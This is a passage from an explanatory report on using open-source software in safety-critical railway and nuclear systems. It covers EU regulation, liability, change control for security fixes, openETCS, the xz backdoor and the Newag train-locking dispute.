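A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, and may not put the CE marking on the software it supports. The CE marking is the manufacturer's statement that a product meets EU requirements. A library that comes only from a steward therefore has no CE marking, so the manufacturer that builds it into a product has to check its security by other means.

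Many of the borderline cases depend on what a company charges for. Under the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, charging for technical support can make a supply commercial if the price does more than recover costs. The European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 is more lenient. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance says that offering separate paid support does not by itself place free software on the market. The guidance is not binding, so a court could take a stricter view. A company that offers nearly identical free and paid versions is the manufacturer of the paid one and has a steward's duties for the free one. Code that a company shows only to paying customers does not count as open-source under the Act, whatever its licence.

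According to Orrick, a manufacturer that uses an open-source library must ensure that its finished product complies, including every component, but it does not become responsible for the library's own compliance. The European Union suggests checking whether the library receives regular security updates, whether public databases list known vulnerabilities in it, and whether it passes additional security tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability must report it to the maintainers and correct it in its own product. If it has written a correction, it must share the code with the maintainers, even where the licence would let it keep its changes private.

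Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the official reporting platform opened with no field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need their own records to show that they reported on time.

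### What the Act means for railways

Railway organisations disagreed early on about what the Act should cover. CER (2023), which represents railway operators and infrastructure companies, objected to leaving out the rail supply industry. UITP (2023), the public transport association, joined a call to exempt extensions of existing networks, because new equipment might not work with the old. The final Act includes rail suppliers and has no general exemption for extensions.

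Both associations later worked with UNIFE, the suppliers' association, on its *Expert Guidance on the Implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guide treats an interlocking, a radio block centre or a whole train as a product if a company supplies it as one. These products fall into the Act's default class, so their manufacturers can assess them without an outside body.

Operating systems and hypervisors belong to stricter classes when companies sell them separately, but containing one does not move an interlocking into a stricter class. The Act also lets the manufacturer of an open-source product in these classes assess the product itself if it publishes the technical documentation.

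The Act applies to individual units rather than designs. If a supplier places one interlocking on the market in November 2027 and an identical one in January 2028, only the second has to meet the full requirements. The first has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it, but its manufacturer must still report any exploited vulnerabilities it learns about.

Extensions to old networks must comply too, but a manufacturer can keep an old, less secure interface if the new equipment could not otherwise work with the existing system. The manufacturer must justify this in the documentation and deal with the resulting risk, for example by adding protection around the interface.

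Open code also makes it easier for a railway to change its own equipment. In UNIFE's reading, a railway that substantially modifies a product only for its own use does not legally become its manufacturer, but the original manufacturer can no longer be responsible for the whole product. UNIFE's guide therefore recommends that the railway take on some or all of the manufacturer's obligations unless the two agree on support.

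The guide has no legal force, and EIM (2026), an association of European rail infrastructure managers, believes the guide could confuse readers because it deviates from the Act. A railway should therefore settle these points in its contracts instead of relying on the guide.

### Compensation for injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that injure people, without proof of negligence. It does not cover open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

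Suppose a passenger is hurt because a free open-source library makes a train's on-board computer brake too late. The volunteers who wrote the library are exempt, but the manufacturer that built it into the computer is not. The manufacturer also cannot rely on the licence disclaimer, because the directive does not allow contracts to limit liability towards the injured person. If a company had sold the library, the passenger could claim against that company as well.

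A missing update can also be a defect. The European Union notes that a manufacturer could be liable if a lack of security updates makes its product unsafe and this causes damage. Claims normally expire ten years after the product entered the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Trains can run for much longer than ten years, but a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product.

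A railway cannot recover lost revenue under the directive when an interlocking stops, so it needs a contract that covers the loss. The directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents if it is covered by an international convention that the country has ratified. Under the Paris Convention, for instance, the plant operator is liable to victims even if a supplier's software caused the accident.

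### Copyleft and locked versions

Some licences, including the GPL, are "copyleft", which means that anyone who distributes the program or a modified version must make the source code available under the same licence. In safety projects, a supplier may fear having to reveal its signalling logic, and an operator may fear that the right to modify code conflicts with keeping an approved version locked.

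The Linux kernel uses version 2 of the GPL, with a note that the licence does not cover ordinary programs merely because they use the kernel's services. A supplier can therefore run a closed interlocking program on Linux, but must provide the source of the kernel it ships, including any changes it has made. Building a GPL library into the interlocking program is riskier, because the licence may then apply to the combined program. A supplier that wants to keep its code closed usually chooses a library with different terms.

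Version 3 of the GPL requires manufacturers of goods for personal or household use to give buyers the information they need to install modified software. The requirement does not apply if nobody can install a modified version, for instance because the program is in read-only memory. It also does not cover interlockings and trip computers, since they are not household goods. Version 2 has no such explicit rule, but it requires distributors to provide the scripts that control installation, and people disagree about how much this implies.

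The GPL gives permission under copyright law only. A railway may modify its copy of the kernel and run it in a laboratory, but it may not use that copy to control trains without the approvals that any other change needs. Copyleft therefore rarely conflicts with locked versions. However, a supplier that keeps poor records may deliver one version and publish the source of another, which breaks the licence and means the supplier has lost track of what it installed.

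### One security fix, step by step

Suppose an interlocking and a reactor protection system both contain version 5.1 of an open-source communication library. The library's developers discover that a message that misstates its own length can make the program overwrite its own memory. They fix this in version 5.3, which also includes 200 unrelated changes.

The supplier can adopt version 5.3 or copy the one correction into version 5.1, which engineers call backporting. Backporting leaves much less to examine, but it produces a version that nobody else uses. In a nuclear safety system, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software would expect the change to go through roughly these stages:

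1. **Impact analysis.** The engineers who make the change list every part of the software and every data item it affects, and show that the requirements are still met. They pay particular attention to the boundaries between changed and unchanged code.
2. **Implementation and testing.** They make the change to the standard of the original work, then repeat earlier tests to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. The impact analysis helps them choose these regression tests.
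3. **Independent review.** Qualified people who did not propose, design or implement the change examine its effect on safety and recommend approval or rejection. Independent reviewers also check the test specification before tests begin at the plant.
4. **Tests at the plant.** Staff test the new version on the installed computer. If they find that the correction itself is wrong, the next attempt starts again as a new change.
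5. **Release.** The licensee updates the safety case before using the new version, and staff check that the copy they have loaded is complete and uncorrupted.

Even a small correction can have side effects. If the new length check takes 5 microseconds per message and an interlocking handles 2,000 messages in each 200-millisecond cycle, the check adds 10 milliseconds, or 5% of the cycle. This is harmless if the computer has time to spare, but otherwise the security fix could delay a safety function.

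For this reason, the Task Force does not distinguish between major and minor changes to safety systems. It also wants the program held in read-only memory, so that neither a fault nor an intruder can alter it during operation. This means nobody can send out a correction overnight, as a phone maker does.

The railway standard, EN 50716, does distinguish minor changes from others. A minor change has to meet only the maintenance clause, but CENELEC expects the assessor to examine whether the supplier has classified the change correctly. In the 2011 edition of EN 50128, the maintenance clause required a record of each change, an analysis of its effect on the whole system, and retesting and reassessment according to the safety integrity level. A backported length check might count as minor, but it would be harder to justify that classification for version 5.3 because it includes 200 other changes.

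### Does the fix need a new approval?

Laws differ on which changes count as significant. A security update that only reduces the risk of attack is not a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, and UNIFE gives the example of an interlocking update that removes vulnerabilities. If the same update added remote access for diagnosis, it would change the product's intended purpose and require a new conformity assessment. In both cases, whether the interlocking is still safe to run trains is a separate question.

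In rail, the proposer must decide again whether the change is significant for safety under Regulation 402/2013. A correction that does not change the functions normally counts as maintenance. For an upgrade, the national safety authority decides whether the work needs a new authorisation, for example because it could reduce the overall level of safety.

American nuclear licensees apply a similar test under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. They can make a change without a licence amendment if, among other conditions, it does not more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction or create a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed. Adding a well-understood length check could qualify, but installing a new communication library in all four divisions of a protection system might not, because a fault in the library could disable all four at once.

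### When leaving the flaw in place is safer

A licensee does not always have to install the correction. Chapter 1.8 of the Task Force's common position requires licensees to mitigate every known vulnerability, either by removing it or by protecting the system against it. For example, if the protection system sends data to outside networks but receives none, an attacker on those networks cannot deliver the malformed message.

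The licensee would still have to consider other routes into the system. The Task Force names removable media as a significant means of attack, and a maintenance technician's memory stick could carry the message past the one-way connection. Whenever anyone has physical access to a safety system, the Task Force requires at least two people to be present who can recognise harmful activity.

Security measures can endanger safety. Malware scanning takes processor time, and restricting access to information may keep it from someone who needs it to make a safety decision. The Task Force therefore applies the same change procedure to security corrections as to other corrections, and asks licensees to watch for conflicts between patching and safety.

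This approach fits less easily with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. The two are compatible if the manufacturer offers the correction promptly and the operator decides when to install it. UNIFE similarly says that operators must accept security updates and that both sides must plan them. But once the correction is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw, so the operator needs other protection until the new version is running.

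### Freeze a version or follow the project?

Railway products can last 25 or even 50 years, according to UNIFE, and developing and delivering them takes about ten years on average. At their usual pace, Linux developers would publish between 120 and 180 main versions during a 30-year service life. A kernel chosen at the start of a ten-year project would be 40 to 60 versions behind by the first day of operation.

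Software support rarely lasts as long as the equipment. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a Linux Foundation project, maintains selected kernels for at least ten years, which is unusually long. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the support period must reflect how long people will use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's life is shorter. UNIFE interprets this as "a reasonable proportion of the expected use time". If an interlocking runs for 30 years but has only ten years of support, somebody else must deal with its vulnerabilities for the other 20, and the buyer should know who that is before signing the contract.

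Freezing a version protects the evidence. The certificate still applies, the operating hours keep adding up, and engineers know the remaining faults. But each year the frozen code differs more from the code the open-source developers are working on, so their corrections become harder to backport, and fewer of them remember the old version. Eventually the supplier is maintaining a private program with little help from the community that made the code attractive.

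Following every release would instead bring in corrections faster than they could be handled one at a time. Linux developers register thousands of vulnerabilities a year. If they registered 4,000, and 99% concerned code that a particular system did not include, the other 40 would still be nearly one a week. If each correction took six weeks to analyse, test and install, handling a year's corrections one after another would take more than four and a half years.

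Combining corrections saves time but makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem. The Task Force recommends making one change at a time unless the changes are independent, and wants no more than one change in progress on a safety system once the reactor contains fuel.

Codethink argues for regularly taking in the open-source project's corrections and automating much of the work, including tests that run before each change enters the product. This could make updates much cheaper, and the supplier would never have to jump 60 versions at once. But Codethink sells this kind of work, and automated tests cannot replace the independent review and plant tests that nuclear regulators require. The newest version is also not always the safest. In 2024, releases of the xz compression library contained a hidden backdoor.

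The case for freezing software is strongest for a small category A program, because it changes rarely, can be isolated from outside networks, and needs another full examination for every new version. Regular updates are easiest to justify for software that connects a system to the outside world, because attackers reach it first. Designers can therefore put the network functions on a separate computer that checks incoming messages and has no safety function of its own. Staff can then update that computer often, provided that the safety software behind it stays safe whatever that computer sends.

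For a railway platform on Linux, a workable compromise is to keep one long-supported kernel, backport important fixes and move to a newer kernel every few years. The supplier should budget for those moves from the start, including the tests and the assessor's time. If it waits until support has ended, it may have to replace the kernel in a hurry while attackers are already exploiting a flaw that nobody else will fix.

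## Public code and confidential safety evidence

A railway that runs the same program for 30 years needs both the source code and enough of the safety evidence to have each change assessed. An open-source licence provides only the code, and suppliers often keep the evidence confidential or sell it. In other cases, the code has never been made public, but inspectors can read it.

### Who gets to see what

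Arrangements differ between contracts and countries, but they usually look roughly like this:

| Material | Regulator and assessor | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | What they need for their examination | If it is open-source or the contract provides it | Open-source code only |
| Requirements | Yes | Usually, often in confidence | The common ETCS specification, but rarely a product's own requirements |
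| Tests and results | Yes | Often as part of a paid package | Some open projects |
| Proofs | Yes, where they exist | By contract | A few projects, such as HARDENS |
| Assessment report | Yes | Sometimes the report, sometimes only the certificate | Usually only the certificate |
| Configuration of the plant or line | Yes | Yes | Very little |

ThreadX and Ferrocene show that a project can publish its code and charge for safety documents. A good reason to charge is that it splits the cost of assessment among companies. If 20 companies share a €1 million assessment, each pays €50,000. If the project gives the results away, each company has a reason to wait until another has paid.

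Charging for the safety manual can also make the software less safe to use. An engineer who builds the public code without the manual may break a condition of use without knowing it exists. A project could avoid this by publishing the manual and the list of known faults, and charging only for the signed certificate, the detailed results and support. Most customers would still have to pay, because their own assessors will ask for the certificate and results.

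At Sizewell B, reviewers and analysts examined about 100,000 lines of confidential code. Keeping the code private prevented anyone else from repeating their examination, but did not weaken it.

### Why Deutsche Bahn wanted "open proofs"

Railways normally buy ETCS on-board computers with the software supplied only as executable code. According to Hase, this leaves the railway dependent on the manufacturer for every correction and change, at whatever price the manufacturer asks. He calls this "vendor lock-in".

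Most of the work on a large program comes after the first delivery. Hase cites an AT&T communications program that more than tripled in size over 17 releases. He estimated that only about 10% of the final code had survived unchanged from the first version. If ETCS software develops the same way, the purchase price a railway negotiates covers only a small part of the eventual work. A warranty lasts a few years, but railways expect to maintain electronic equipment for at least 20.

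One traditional remedy is escrow, in which the supplier deposits the source code with a third party that releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. Hase considered this a poor substitute for open code, because the new maintainers would first have to learn a program they had never seen.

Hase's alternative, "open proofs", puts the development tools, specifications, test records and safety case under open licences along with the code. Another company could then correct the program, update the safety case and have the new version authorised without the original supplier's help. Hase points out that nobody would seriously refuse a railway this freedom for a wheel or a load-bearing carriage part.

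He also proposed a way to pay for it. A supplier could sell each new function under a commercial licence until it had recovered the development cost, then release the function as open-source software, free to railways that could wait.

### What openETCS delivered

Deutsche Bahn led the openETCS research project from July 2012 to December 2015. The partners included the suppliers Alstom, Siemens and GE, as well as railways and universities. Hase (2014), in *An openETCS@ITEA2 project update*, lists three intended results:

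- a set of tools for turning the written ETCS specification into a formal model;
- the model itself, which engineers could run to check how the specified functions behave;
- on-board software generated from the model.

The on-board software was for a "non-vital" reference unit, meaning one that did not have to fail safely, and was not meant to meet SIL 4. It had to calculate correctly, but it didn't need protection against a failed memory chip. Test laboratories would run it beside a supplier's product and compare the results. If the reference unit started to brake 1,000 metres before the end of a movement authority and the product started at 900, at least one of them might implement the specification incorrectly, and engineers could find out which without endangering a train.

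Hase hoped the software would later run in ordinary on-board computers too. A supplier would then have had to add a fail-safe platform and a safety case for the complete product.

Anyone could read the project's files and comment on them in public. Only people whose employers guaranteed that they met the competence requirements of EN 50128 could change the official versions. Outsiders who contributed more than about 200 characters had to identify themselves to the project office, mainly so that the project could be sure of the copyright.

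After comparing more than 20 tools, the project's partners concluded that open tools for strictly formal modelling and certifiable code generation would not be ready for several more years. As a compromise, they chose SCADE, a commercial product already certified for SIL 4 work. Outsiders could still read the published results, but they needed a SCADE licence to repeat the code generation.

ITEA's *openETCS* page lists more than 40 technical documents from the project, including the source code, models, test results and an assessment report. One is a safety case for the tools and processes. The partners therefore published much of the evidence for how they worked, but they did not produce an on-board unit that a railway could download and put into service.

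According to ITEA's *openETCS* (2014), a leaflet about the project's results, Deutsche Bahn expected the cost of buying and installing an on-board unit to fall from €350,000 to €100,000 by 2020. Annual software maintenance would fall from more than €4,000 to less than €1,000 per unit. The total over 20 years would fall from about €430,000 to €120,000. These were forecasts by organisations with an interest in the project, and the leaflet does not separate the effect of the open licence from that of standardisation.

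### The open-source licence for the ICE trains

When Deutsche Bahn ordered ETCS equipment for its existing ICE-T high-speed trains, it also asked for an open-source licence for the on-board software. *openETCS* (2016), an article in the German journal *ZEVrail*, reports that the contract was the first to include such a licence, together with a software maintenance agreement.

The licence's later history is less clear. Hase reported in 2014 that Deutsche Bahn had contracted for the licence, and ITEA's leaflet lists openETCS on-board units for four classes of ICE train. Neither mentions a public release of the source code. An open-source licence gives rights to whoever receives the software, so a supplier could fulfil such a contract by delivering the source to Deutsche Bahn alone. That could free the railway from depending on the supplier without letting outsiders review the code.

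The contract shows that a large customer can obtain open-source terms for safety software, but it provides no evidence that public review improved a SIL 4 product.

### The "many eyes" argument

Hase's safety argument relies on the programmer Eric Raymond's rule that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The assessor's report for Deutsche Bahn made a similar claim about independent programmers. Hase estimated that each ETCS on-board computer would enter service with 100 to 1,000 undetected errors, of which one in a hundred might be dangerous. He had to use error rates from other industries because signalling manufacturers did not publish their source code.

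A simple calculation shows when the argument works. If each reader has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault, and the readers' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n readers notices it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| People who actually read the code | Chance that somebody notices the fault |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

A million downloads do not help find faults if only two people read the relevant function. Readers also tend to miss the same things, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If 30% of the faults are visible only to someone who understands railway braking, a thousand readers without that knowledge will find at most 70%.

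Many users of open-source programs in the computer industry can also improve them, but Hase thought it unlikely that many railway operators would have that expertise. AI systems can now search code that no volunteer would choose to read, so the shortage of readers is less serious.

Hase also quotes the software researcher David Wheeler, who compares safety software to mathematical proofs. Mathematicians publish their proofs because expert reviewers miss errors that others find later, and Wheeler asks why safety software should receive less scrutiny. The comparison is a good argument for publishing proofs as well as code, but a weaker reason to expect that people will read them, since a famous theorem attracts more interest than the diagnostic routine of an interlocking.

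According to Hase, studies suggested that backdoors (hidden ways into a program) lasted on average for days or at most a few weeks in well-managed open-source projects, and for months or even years in closed ones. Accidental faults can last much longer in public code. Heartbleed, for example, remained in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years.

### The xz backdoor

The backdoor in the xz compression library was a more direct test, because the attacker worked in public. Many Linux systems include xz, but for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and eventually published releases.

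In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of the library with a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the remote login service. The hidden program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test data. The build instruction that extracted it and added it to the library appeared only in the release packages, so a reviewer who read the repository would not have seen that instruction, although distributors used it to build the library.

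Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the xz library and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first affected release. The affected releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions and few production systems.

Supporters of open code can point out that Freund was not assigned to examine xz, and that he could trace the problem through several public programs without asking a supplier's permission. But he found the backdoor because logins were slow, which a more careful attacker might have avoided. No reviewer had found it by reading the code, and in more than two years nobody had established who Jia Tan was.

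Hase's proposal that only "trusted developers" may change the official code would not have stopped this attack, because Jia Tan was a trusted developer. The stricter openETCS rules would have made the attack harder, since somebody would have had to name a real employer and show suitable qualifications. Those rules would not stop a qualified employee who had been bribed or threatened.

A safety project can build the program from the reviewed repository and account for every difference between the repository and the release package. It can also have two organisations compile the same source separately and compare the results, but this alone would have missed the xz backdoor if both had started from the same release package.

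The compiler needs a check of its own. Hase describes a demonstration by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, in which a compiler inserts a backdoor into other programs even though their source code is clean. Wheeler's defence uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
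3. Compare the new file with the one that the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the files are identical, the source code accounts for everything in the suspect compiler, unless both compilers contain the same hidden addition. This check requires that source code, which is a strong reason to include tools in "open proofs".

### The locked trains in Poland

Closed software can also behave in ways its users don't expect. The Polish manufacturer Newag builds electric trains called Impuls. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), could not get some of them to start after maintenance, so in 2022 it brought in Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. The researchers had no source code, so they copied the program from the trains' controllers and decompiled it, turning the machine code back into something an engineer can read.

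The researchers reported that the software locked trains under particular conditions. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, gives several examples:

- Some trains locked when their satellite position was within areas that covered independent workshops.
- One condition was that a train had not moved for more than 21 days.
- One train, numbered 31WE-015, locked from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. The researchers linked this to maintenance planned at an independent workshop for November 2021.

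RAILTARGET also reports a function meant to stop a train after a million kilometres. The problem affected more than one workshop. A member of Dragon Sector, quoted by Railway Supply, said that ten organisations had requested investigations into faults in 29 vehicles.

Dragon Sector unlocked trains by changing values in the memory that holds the controller's settings. The researchers did not change the program, because a modified version would have needed new certification before the train could legally run. They did not unlock 31WE-015, because its lock depended on the date and they would have had to change the program. According to Railway Technology, Dragon Sector said all the vehicles still ran the original software.

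Before going public, the researchers informed Poland's computer emergency response team in December 2022, and it found their conclusions credible, according to Gizmodo's *Polish Train Bricking Scandal Reportedly Kept Under Wraps by Government Officials* (2023). The team took the case to several government officials in May 2023. The Polish press published the story in December 2023.

### Newag's denial and the court cases

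Newag denies putting locking code in the trains. Its spokesman told Woźniak that the company's source code contained no such function. In December 2023 the company suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), a white paper on the dispute, Newag blames unauthorised interference for anomalies in the control system and says this endangered passengers. It also accuses the researchers of publishing instructions for hacking trains, and warns that other manufacturers use the same controllers.

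According to Woźniak, a critic of Newag, the company states in its copyright suit that the Dragon Sector researchers installed no modified software. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-13/20 that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors. Newag uses its statement to argue that the ruling does not apply, because the researchers changed only a stored value and corrected no error. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without first understanding the program.

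The parties have taken the dispute to court:

- Newag filed two suits against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*, it wants $1.7 million in one court for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and $1.36 million in another for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights.
- The copyright trial began in August 2024. Newag asked the judge to exclude the public, and the judge refused.
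- SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and compensation for the time that trains stood idle, according to Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. They also report that the Polish competition authority and prosecutors took up the case.
- The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announces an audit that began in March 2024. It concerns a regional government's contract with Newag for 17 trains.

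It is unclear how far the suits had progressed by late 2026. The note on court cases in the company's 2025 accounts (Newag, 2026) covers only land disputes, but that does not show the suits had ended. The claims about who wrote the locking code therefore remain contested.

Public source code might have exposed such a lock before anyone bought the trains, but a court could settle the dispute without publishing the code. It could appoint an expert to compile Newag's source code with the original tools and compare the result with the program in the controllers. If the two matched, the expert could look for the lock in the source. If they differed, the court would know that the trains were running other software and could ask who had installed it.

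A safety assessor might not have objected to such a lock. A train that cannot leave a workshop is normally in a safe state, so the lock does not necessarily violate any safety requirement. A customer's engineers, if they had been allowed to read the code, would have had a better reason than the assessor to look for the lock.

Woźniak proposes that publicly funded equipment run on open-source software, or that the operator at least receive the source code, full documentation and permission to let other companies modify the program. The second option would solve most of the repair problem without publishing anything.

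### What secrecy protects

Newag's complaint about hacking instructions raises the usual objection to open code, that it helps attackers. Public code does save them time, but Dragon Sector examined the Impuls software without the source in about two months, and an attacker with access to a controller could do the same. A system that relies on secret code for its safety is therefore at risk once somebody steals one computer. Hase also argues that licence terms stop law-abiding customers from analysing a program but do not stop criminals.

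The configuration of a particular plant deserves more protection than a general-purpose library. A flaw in version 5.1 of a communication library may be public knowledge, but an attacker gains much more from learning that a certain reactor still runs that version, which computer it runs on, and how maintenance staff connect to that computer. A licensee can use public code and keep these plant details confidential.

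Nuclear law makes a similar distinction. In the United States, an applicant can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets, and normally supplies a redacted version of the document for publication. British law makes it an offence to disclose, intentionally or recklessly, information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site. These rules do not make ordinary open-source code secret, but they can prevent a licensee from publishing the part of its safety case that explains how the plant uses the code.

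Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy when every supplier must implement the same functions. Hase argues that the essential knowledge about ETCS is already in its public specification, and that suppliers can still compete on hardware, installation and service. A supplier that has spent 30 years refining an interlocking has more to lose from publishing its program. It can reasonably refuse to do so but still show the program to the assessor and, under a confidentiality agreement, to the customer.

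### What public review adds to a paid assessor

An independent assessor works to an agreed scope, and outsiders are useful mainly because they aren't bound by it. Nobody hired Freund to study a compression library, and SPS wanted to get its trains to start rather than assess their compliance with a standard. Outsiders can also keep examining software for years after the assessor has signed the report, and they may find that the assessor was wrong.

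For that last purpose, publishing the assessment findings can be more useful than publishing the code. On the Cambrian line, another engineer who had seen the assessor's finding and the supplier's reply might have asked where the missing independent assessment was, but would have had no reason to ask after seeing only the source code.

Public readers of the code cannot replace the assessor because nobody can require them to complete a review. An assessor who reports no serious findings should have a record of which documents and functions the team examined and how, but there is usually no such record when the public reports no faults.

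Outsiders also lack access to the complete system. They cannot inspect the track data of a particular interlocking, interview its developers or watch a test at the plant. If they find a fault, the maintainers may disagree or have no time to answer. Under the nuclear common position, by contrast, the project has to resolve every safety question the assessors raise.

A supplier that wants both kinds of review has to pay for at least one. It can commission reviewers to examine one specific version of the code, publish their findings where security allows, and assign an engineer to answer later reports from the public. The assessor can then check how the supplier dealt with each report.
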